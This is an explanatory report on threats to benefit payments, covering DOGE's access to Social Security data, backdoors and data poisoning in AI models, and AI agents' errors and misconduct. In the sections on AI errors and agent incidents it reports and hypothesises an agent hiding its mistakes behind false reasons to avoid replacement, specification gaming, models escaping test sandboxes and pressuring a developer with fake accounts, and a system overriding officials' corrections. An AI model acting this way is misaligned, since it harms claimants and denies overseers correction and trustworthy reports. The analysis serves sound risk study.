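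A union and two other groups sued over DOGE's access to SSA data. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland temporarily blocked that access, describing the search for fraud as "a fishing expedition". According to MeriTalk, an injunction in April allowed access only to anonymised data, and only by trained and vetted staff. Mealey's *En Banc 4th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Suit Over DOGE Access* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in June 2025 and that an appeals court vacated it on April 10, 2026.

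The appeals court held that the groups had failed to show they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief, based on the evidence available when the injunction began (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026)). It did not decide that all of DOGE's access had been lawful. The case then went back to the trial court (The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026)). The judge ordered the government to provide evidence on whether DOGE had disobeyed her earlier orders (Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). On June 26, she refused to rescind or suspend that order (Hollander (2026), in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*).

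Courts reached different results in other cases. In a separate suit covering the Treasury and other agencies, a trial judge found that the agencies had probably violated the Privacy Act, Mahomet Daily reports. An appeals panel overturned her injunction, and its decision took formal effect in 2026 after the court refused a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). In October, a New York court ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the law by disclosing millions of federal employees' records to DOGE. The court has yet to decide on a remedy, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026). The ruling does not settle the SSA case, which concerns a different agency.

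### What the government admitted about the data

Some facts about SSA come from the government's own corrections in January 2026, when the Justice Department told the trial court that earlier statements in the case had been wrong. The law professor Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations, five of which came from declarations by SSA staff. Democracy Forward (2026), counsel for the groups that sued, listed earlier assurances it considered false, including that SSA had given a complete list of the record systems DOGE could access and that safeguards kept private servers separate from SSA's systems.

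In the filing, the Justice Department acknowledged that DOGE staff had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose server SSA had not approved for that use. SSA could not determine exactly what they had shared or whether it was still on the server, according to filing excerpts published by Rep. John Larson's office. Two DOGE employees had also been in contact with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, and one of them had signed an agreement with it. The Week's *DOGE shared Social Security data, DOJ says* reports that this employee may have compared SSA data with voter rolls.

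The corrections do not settle whether SSA's data reached the advocacy group. SSA said it had not yet seen evidence that it did, AARP reports. The agency referred both employees to a federal watchdog over possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by government employees (Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026)). A referral starts an inquiry and does not establish guilt.

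An anonymous whistleblower also alleged that a former DOGE engineer had kept SSA databases and put at least one on a thumb drive. Rep. John Larson's office says that SSA, the engineer and the company where the engineer later worked all denied it. The Washington Post reports that SSA's inspector general is investigating.

### Marking living people as dead

The most serious allegation about benefits concerns SSA's death file, which banks, employers and government agencies use to check whether someone is alive. In 2025 SSA moved 6,100 immigrants into the file. The Washington Post reports that some of them later went to SSA offices, proved they were alive and had their records restored. Leland Dudek, SSA's acting commissioner at the time, told the newspaper that he had heard legal concerns about the practice and had changed "death" to "ineligible" in the file's name.

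Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior SSA executive, alleges that officials wanted to go much further. He says the Department of Homeland Security supplied a list of 2.7 million people to mark as dead. Schofield and a deputy checked a sample of 25 and found that many were alive, including US citizens and lawful permanent residents. According to his disclosure, quoted in FedScoop's *Democrats push SSA on reported DOGE plan to ‘kill off’ living individuals*, a DOGE official said on a phone call that the purpose was to make people either leave the country because of the hardship or go to an SSA office, where staff could direct them to immigration officers who would detain them.

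SSA replied that it "did not add a list of 2.7 million names" to the death file, but did not say whether anyone had proposed doing so. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer The Washington Post's questions about the plan, though its spokeswoman defended sharing information between agencies. A lawyer for Antonio Gracias, another DOGE member who had worked at SSA, said Gracias knew nothing about the plan. The evidence for the larger plan is therefore mainly Schofield's account, and is weaker than the evidence for the 6,100 changes.

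The allegation also shows how a false status can stop payments without anyone changing the payment file. If the invented agency marked 6,100 recipients as dead, it would withhold 9.15 million dollars a month. Marking 2.7 million as dead would withhold about 4 billion dollars, more than a quarter of its monthly payments. Many of the people on the real lists, however, may not have been receiving benefits. At the agency's normal rate of 20,000 record changes of all kinds a day, clerks would need 135 working days to make 2.7 million changes, but a program could apply the whole list in one run.

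A large number of changes does not prove abuse, though. In October 2026 SSA said that it had corrected nearly 50 million Social Security number records as part of its anti-fraud work, according to Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026). A program that blocked every bulk change would also block legitimate corrections. Someone has to check where the list came from and whether it is accurate, as Schofield says he did with his sample.

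### How AI could change insider abuse

In these accounts, no AI system changed a person's record. People sought the access, copied the data and gave the instructions. The events are still relevant to AI because they show how much an agency can depend on employees who question an order. Schofield says he refused to help with the larger plan after SSA's lawyers warned it could be illegal. In the smaller case, he says, someone in the technology office added the death dates while he and his team were still looking for a lawful way to respond.

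An official who wanted to record a list of living people as dead might need fewer people to cooperate if the order went to an AI agent instead of staff. The agent could refuse, since developers train models to decline some harmful requests, and a well-designed agent might ask for evidence. But the official could describe the list as a routine correction. Unless the agent had access to other records and instructions to check them, it might have no way to discover that the people were alive.

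Insiders with limited access could also exploit an agent. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged technology group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. At a benefits agency, an employee without permission to edit bank accounts might ask an agent with that permission to do it.

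AI agents could make some abuse easier to investigate, because software can record every tool an agent uses. In-person conversations and files copied to an unapproved server are harder to trace. However, the log has to include who made the request, what material the agent read and what action it took. Otherwise, investigators could tell only that the agent used its own account.

### Backdoors in AI models

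An attacker could also alter a model before a benefits agency uses it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. They are more concerned about subversion because performance tests can often reveal sabotage.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions an attacker has chosen. An attacker can plant one by adding documents to a model's training text that connect a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with unwanted behaviour. The model learns this connection as it learns other patterns, and appears to work normally when the trigger is absent. Programmers can inspect ordinary software for suspicious instructions, but a model's learned behaviour is not written in lines of code they can read.

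Suppose the invented agency buys a model with a backdoor and lets it process changes of bank account. A criminal puts the backdoor's secret phrase in a letter, and the model approves a fraudulent change that it would normally reject. Better training may help a model resist prompt injection, which has to mislead the model when it reads the letter. With a backdoor, the model already links the phrase to the unwanted behaviour, and the phrase might look as harmless as a street name.

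Ordinary testing could easily miss a backdoor. If the trigger were a random string of eight lower-case letters and digits, it could be any of about 2.8 trillion strings, and a laboratory trying a million a day would need more than 7,000 years to test them all. Researchers can look for backdoors in other ways, such as examining the model's internal numbers, but Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences underdeveloped.

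An attacker may need surprisingly little malicious text to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant backdoors in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. An attacker therefore might not need to control a fixed share of the training text, a task that would become much harder as developers used more text.

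Banerjee and Aarne think this suggests that a small number of documents could poison models of any size. That goes beyond what the experiments established, since many current models have far more than 13 billion parameters. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly, so it is unwise to assume that size protects a model. The original result may apply more directly to an agency running a smaller model on its own computers.

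Coding agents create a different danger because their work can affect everyone the agency pays. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a popular coding agent. When the agent recognises an American software environment, it adds subtle security flaws, but rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. Its developer discovers the attack nine months after release. In that time, $135 billion would pass through the invented agency's payment system. Programmers would then have to recheck all the code the agent had helped write.

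### Secret loyalties and the limits of the evidence

A model with a secret loyalty would pursue an attacker's interests across many situations without a particular trigger. In a benefits agency, it might delay payments when a delay would help the attacker, or recommend that officials give it more access. It would also have to hide this from its operators and choose suitable moments to act. Such a model is much harder to create than one with a backdoor that performs one action after seeing one phrase.

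Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently that a sophisticated secret loyalty would require. Models have advanced quickly since then, so their judgement provides limited reassurance. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in May 2026 that agents may behave differently during tests, and that some AI systems had shown a capacity for strategic deception. These abilities could help a model conceal a secret loyalty, but they do not show that anyone has given it one.

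A simpler form of tampering has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this planted a weakness that let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. The case shows that one person can influence a widely used model through public training data, although bypassing a chatbot's restrictions is very different from controlling a government payment.

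Nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor that diverted benefits, or a secretly loyal model operating inside a benefits agency. To redirect someone's pension, a backdoor would have to survive the developer's checks and later training. The agency would also have to choose that model and connect it to bank records, and the trigger would have to reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to have more reason to try as governments give AI agents more of their administrative work.

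## Errors and unwanted actions by the AI itself

An AI system can also harm claimants by making a mistake or doing something its operators never wanted, even when there is no attacker, corrupt official or tampered model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, all of which overseers need to detect. A benefits agency also has to find the cause of the problem, because the repair depends on it.

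### Three ways to close a claim wrongly

A malfunction is a failure caused by an error or breakdown, not by the AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with its operator's. Suppose a claimant sends a social security agency a payslip for $150. An AI agent assigned to check her eligibility misreads the amount as $1,500 and closes her claim because that income is over the limit.

A badly specified goal can cause harm even when the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an agency tells an agent to cut the backlog by 2,000 claims in a week. The agent can close a difficult claim for missing evidence in seconds, which is much faster than deciding it. It therefore asks 2,000 people with complicated medical histories for more records by the next day and closes their claims when they don't reply, meeting the target without deciding any of the claims. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system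 achieves the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended. Suppose a social security agency plans to replace an AI agent if more than 2 percent of its decisions are wrong. The agent closes a claim by mistake, notices the error, and enters a false reason in the file so that the case won't count against it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists concealing errors as a sign of self-preserving behaviour. The agent could do this without wanting to survive in any human sense. Its training might have rewarded reports that looked successful, and it might have learned to produce them whether or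 not they were true.

Sources use these terms differently, and the Australian Signals Directorate discusses specification gaming under the heading of goal misalignment. The distinction matters in practice because officials wrote the backlog target and can rewrite it, but they have no instruction to correct when the agent tries to protect its own position, since they never told it to do so.

In all of these cases, the file might contain the same entry, "claim closed, insufficient evidence". An investigator could not tell the cases apart from one file, but might be able to from several thousand.

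| Cause | What many closed claims might have in common | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The same type of document, with some errors in the claimant's favour | Correct the reading software and recheck claims with similar documents |
| Badly specified goal | Difficult cases, closed shortly before a target date | Change the target and reopen the claims |
| Misalignment | Reasons that conflict with copies the agent could not edit | Take the agent off the work and have someone else re-examine it |

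Misdiagnosing the cause of an agent's behavior can make things worse. If the agency responds to the backlog by buying faster document software, the agent may close difficult claims sooner. If the agency tells the agent that conceals information to be honest, the agent's later reports are poor evidence that the instruction worked.

The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, grades incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The misread payslip would score nothing on either scale, while the false reason would score high for deceptiveness even though it affected only one person. The backlog agent is harder to grade because someone would have to establish whether it recognised that officials wanted the claims decided.

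### Agents that exceeded their instructions

On August 10, 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that the gym-booking assistant mentioned earlier had made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from the waiting list and could not undo the removal. Its user had asked for the bookings but had not explicitly approved this way of making them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026) linked the case to specification gaming and noted that poorly enforced boundaries and software vulnerabilities make such actions more likely.

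Losing a place in a gym class is a minor harm, and the agency was relying on a news report. But the customer who lost the place had given the assistant no instructions and may have had no reason to check the list. A claimant removed from a queue of pending disability claims would be in much the same position, and might wait months before asking what had happened.

Security testing has revealed more serious incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

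Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Much of the fault was therefore human. An agency could make a similar mistake by connecting a training copy of its payment system to the live records. An AI agent practising on claimants it believed were invented would then change real people's benefits.

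In a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. A clerk who has to approve an agent's changes would have a similar role to the developer's, so human approval may not work as a safeguard if the agent can pressure the approver.

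AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access. After these changes, the institute could resume most of its work in the autumn.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. These figures do not give a reliable rate, because the search included many kinds of transcript in which a model may have had no way to reach an outside system. An earlier search had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

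Nobody has reported that any of these agents changed a benefit record or moved a payment. In the closest case involving financial data, described earlier, Claude tried to use an administrator's role for billing data but was blocked.

### What recent tests measured

Developers now test for this kind of overreach. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 percent for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs,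 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

The cause of the large fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is uncertain. Better training could have made the models more likely to stay within limits, or they could have become better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains why newer models did better than Mythos 5 after the incident at the institute.

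There is plenty of evidence that AI models suspect they are being tested. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering this possibility need not change what a model does. Anthropic's own audits used a narrower measure. Investigators examined the model's internal workings, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

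A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested could be less careful with real benefits claimants. But suspicion could also make a model bolder, if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. The four incidents in Anthropic's review happened when the model's instructions placed it in a simulation. An agent that mistook a strange but genuine claim for a test might handle it in ways it would otherwise avoid.

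Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cyber tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

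METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR states that the company made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

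These ratings concern catastrophes, so a low rating offers little reassurance about misdirected pensions. An agent could wrongly close thousands of claims without affecting the rating. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

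### How errors spread through teams of agents

An agency might divide the work on a claim among several AI agents. One could read the documents, another calculate the amount and a third write to the claimant. If the first agent reads $150 as $1,500, the other two can do their parts correctly and still wrongly refuse the claim in a clearly written letter.

Small error rates add up in such a chain. If five agents each handle 99 percent of cases correctly, and their errors are independent and go uncaught, about 95.1 percent of cases come out right. At the invented agency, around 980 of the 20,000 daily record changes would be wrong. The agents could do better by checking one another's work, but recent experiments suggest that they may not do so unless specifically instructed.

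*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked with 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

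The agents could not meet both goals, because catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal they gave up. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, each working on one part. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

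With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught on average 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An agency therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

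Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, and controlling for all three behaviours reduced the estimated difference between the two from 24 percentage points to 4.

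Problems arise when every agent keeps to its own part of a task and none is responsible for the result. However, operators often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, and an agent that rewrites others' work can also do damage.

Group chat sometimes helped, but neither chat nor having agents review one another's work consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. In a benefits team, that agent would check the final decision against the original payslip instead of accepting the figure the document reader had passed on.

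The explanation is less certain outside the sepsis task. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models. In a third set of experiments, on writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one older model and generally smaller for the others. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built from other companies' models might behave differently.

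The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical scenario in which errors build up without any misreading at the start. A small flaw in how AI agents share work makes them pass the same unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then invent results, and the next agents accept them as true. A benefits agency might first notice that its system was slow and only later find that its decisions were wrong.

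### From tests to a benefits agency

These results are relevant to government agencies because an agency that buys an AI agent will probably get one built on a commercial model, with the same tendencies as the models in the tests. Benefits work also involves a conflict like the one in the sepsis task, because officials want claims settled quickly and cheaply but also correctly.

Other differences weaken the inference. The most alarming incidents involved hacking exercises with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and a claims agent has no reason to break into computers. Anthropic's sandbox was also deliberately weak. Its 3.1 percent rate cannot be applied to the invented agency's 20,000 daily record changes, because the test counted scenarios built to give the model an opportunity to act without authorisation. The rate could be far lower with a strong barrier and an ordinary task, or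 higher if staff had left passwords in files that the agent could read.

The results also go out of date quickly. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 came out within months of each other, and their rates differed by a factor of more than 12. An agency that takes a year to approve a purchase could still be using a model like Mythos 5 when much safer ones are available. It needs results for the model it runs, tested in its own software and with its own permissions.

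Many of the errors that matter may be more ordinary than a sandbox escape. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a separate research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise. Benefits rules are full of nuanced instructions, though many are simpler than frontier research.

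On this view, ordinary error is the larger danger for now. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of the invented agency's record changes wrong, which is 200 errors a day and 4,400 a month. If each error stops or misdirects a whole payment, 6.6 million dollars in monthly benefits fails to reach the right people. An agent could cause this harm without any hidden goal. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which urges governments to prepare for AI systems that escape human control, concedes that there is not yet hard evidence that AI has the potential to do so.

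The main counterargument is that ordinary errors are easier to find. If staff recheck 200 randomly chosen changes a day and can recognise a mistake when they see one, a 1 percent error rate has about a 13 percent chance of going unnoticed on the first day and roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of going unnoticed for five days. This assumes the agent does not influence what the staff see. If it writes the case summaries they rely on and conceals its errors there, they could check thousands of files and find nothing wrong.

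For an agent that handles individual records under narrow permissions, misread documents and badly chosen targets are likely to do more harm in the near term than misalignment. This is less likely to hold for a coding agent, because a single concealed change to the payment program could affect every recipient.

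## Stopped payments, wrong payments and loss of control

A recipient whose money doesn't arrive usually can't tell whether a thief, a programming mistake or a misaligned AI agent is responsible, so it helps to sort failures by what recipients and officials would notice. Payments may stop, they may continue but be wrong, or officials may find that they can't overrule whoever or whatever is making the decisions.

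### Three kinds of failure

A payment has stopped when the person entitled to it receives nothing on the day it is due. If the invented agency misses one weekly batch, 2.5 million people wait for a total of $3.75 billion. The agency still owes them the money and can send it later, so most of the harm comes from the delay. If one recipient in ten misses a rent or loan payment as a result and pays a $40 late fee, the fees alone come to $10 million.

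Officials would probably learn about a missed batch within hours, from their own computers, the banks and many phone calls. But they could easily overlook payments wrongly stopped for individual recipients scattered across the system. In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). If the invented agency wrongly suspended payments to 50,000 people, it would withhold $75 million a month, or half a percent of its spending. Officials might even take the drop in spending as a sign that their eligibility checks were working.

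Silent errors, in which wrong decisions or payments continue while the service appears to work, can go unnoticed for longer. If a mistake in the payment program underpaid 0.4 percent of the agency's recipients by $100 a month, 40,000 people would lose $1,200 each over a year, or $48 million altogether. Monthly spending would fall by only $4 million, less than 0.03 percent of the usual $15 billion. The same drop would occur if about 2,700 people left the rolls. Normal deaths and new claims could easily hide a change that small from a check on monthly totals.

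Checking individual payments works better. A random sample of 1,000 payments has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the underpayments, though staff would have to go back to the original evidence to spot the mistake. Some recipients would notice the missing $100, but others might assume the agency had applied a rule they didn't know about. Overpayments can also hurt recipients when the agency later asks for the money back.

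Loss of control means the responsible officials cannot promptly stop, correct or overrule the system. "Promptly" can reasonably mean before the next payment date, since a correction by then spares the recipient another missed or wrong payment.

Suppose an AI system at the agency decides each month who is still eligible, and it stops paying 1 percent of recipients. These 100,000 people are owed a total of $150 million a month. The other 9.9 million recipients continue to get the right amount on the right day. Officials discover the problem and order the system to resume the missing payments. Clerks restore the records, which takes five working days even if they make no other changes. Overnight, the system suspends the same people again and enters a plausible reason in each file.

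Those correct payments make the refusal harder to end. If officials switch the system off before they have another way to produce the payment file, the next batch won't go out. They would be delaying $3.75 billion for 2.5 million people to help the 25,000 in that batch whom the system refuses to pay, who are owed $37.5 million. If the system refused to pay anybody, officials would lose nothing by turning it off. A tested fallback, such as repeating last month's payments, would also make the decision much easier.

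### How the release of a payment can go wrong

Engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous systems use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such failures in advance. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the ways each command could be unsafe, and works out what might cause each unsafe command.

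*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. The method is attractive partly because it also covers cases where every part of a system works as its designers intended and the whole still causes harm.

At the invented agency, the main loss to prevent is people going without money they are entitled to. The command is the release of a weekly batch of payments, and the controller is the program or AI agent that gives it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four ways a command can be unsafe, which are listed in the table below.

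| How the command goes wrong | Example at the invented agency | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The batch is still waiting on payment day | 2.5 million people receive nothing |
| Given when it causes harm | The agent releases a file that has already gone out | The agency pays $3.75 billion twice |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The batch goes out before that day's changes of bank account enter the file | About 500 people's money, $750,000, goes to their old accounts |
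| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly payments end before a person's entitlement does, or continue after her death | The agency wrongly withholds or pays $1,500 a month |

The *STPA Handbook* applies the last row only to commands that last for some time, such as holding down a brake. Releasing a batch is a single event, so it cannot last too long. A person's monthly award and a suspension both continue over time, so an analyst has to examine those separately.

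A release can also be harmful because of what the file contains. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake can operate during takeoff, when it never should, or brake too weakly or unevenly during landing. Similarly, the agency might pay a dead person, pay $1,400 instead of $1,500, or send the correct amount to the wrong account. The underpayment of 40,000 people is also an error of this kind, even though every batch leaves on time.

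The analyst has to describe the circumstances that make each command unsafe, because the agency normally wants a command like "release the batch" to go through, but it is dangerous if the same file went out an hour earlier. The analyst keeps a command on the list even if existing safeguards could stop it, because the analysis assumes a worst case in which they might fail. A bank might reject a duplicate file, for example, but the agency should still prevent its own agent from sending one.

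Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to manage when AI works much faster than the people supervising it. In the example above, the system could suspend payments to 100,000 people in minutes, but clerks needed five days to restore them.

The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete", while Barrett and colleagues warn that no technique can guarantee to find every hazard. Both can be true, because an analyst can overlook an unsafe release even if every such release fits one of the categories. Barrett and colleagues also limited their detailed work to a simple case in which people control a process that contains AI. They left out systems in which an AI is the controller, which would include an agent that releases payments.

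The same method can be applied to the officials' own commands. Officials might fail to order a stop, order it too late, or lift it too soon. The system might also ignore a correct order. In one scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, an AI system complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its goals.

However, disobedience alone does not prove that officials have lost control. The handbook distinguishes control from obedience and notes that a controller's orders sometimes ought to be disregarded to prevent a loss. For example, an AI agent that refused to mark living people as dead could be protecting recipients from an unlawful order. It matters more whether the people with lawful authority over the agency can still settle the dispute and have their decision carried out.

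People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. Barrett and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing the system in a meaningful way. Governments have a long record of failing to oversee even much simpler programs.

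### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015, the Australian government began Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that "income averaging", as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law.

The tax office had figures for a person's annual income, but the benefit depended on income in each fortnight. The program divided the annual figure evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The program would calculate his income as A$1,000 in every fortnight. If his benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, he would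 appear to owe A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,500, when he owed nothing.

Earlier data matching had found about 300,000 similar discrepancies a year, but staff had investigated only the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious. The automated scheme could send about 20,000 notices a week. People who disagreed with a notice had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

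The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to court findings reported in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* gives a higher estimate of about 450,000 people affected, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Neither source explains who is included in its figure.

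Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop, more than four years after the scheme began. The government later conceded in court that it had lacked a proper legal basis for these debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

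Robodebt was a case of wrong payments because it issued false demands for repayment. It was not a loss of control as defined here, because ministers could have ended it at any time and eventually did so by announcement. According to the Prime Minister's statement, ministers of the previous government spent almost five years dismissing or ignoring concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts. The statement comes from their political opponents, but the royal commission also examined why lawyers, a tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner did not or could not stop the scheme.

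Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address warnings that had not led to action. The commission recommended that managers have a process for responding to feedback from frontline staff, and that the social services department identify all significant tribunal decisions and bring them to its secretary's attention. A recipient can win an appeal without anyone checking whether the same error affects thousands of others.

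Compensation for robodebt is still under way in late 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a A$112 million settlement and gave legal force to the government's promises to withdraw the debts and refund what it had collected. On June 23, 2026, the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, with up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

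SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This closely matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so a large part of it appears to be money that the government had no right to. The refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. SBS also reports that two mothers involved in the case, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, lost their sons to suicide after the sons received Robodebt notices.

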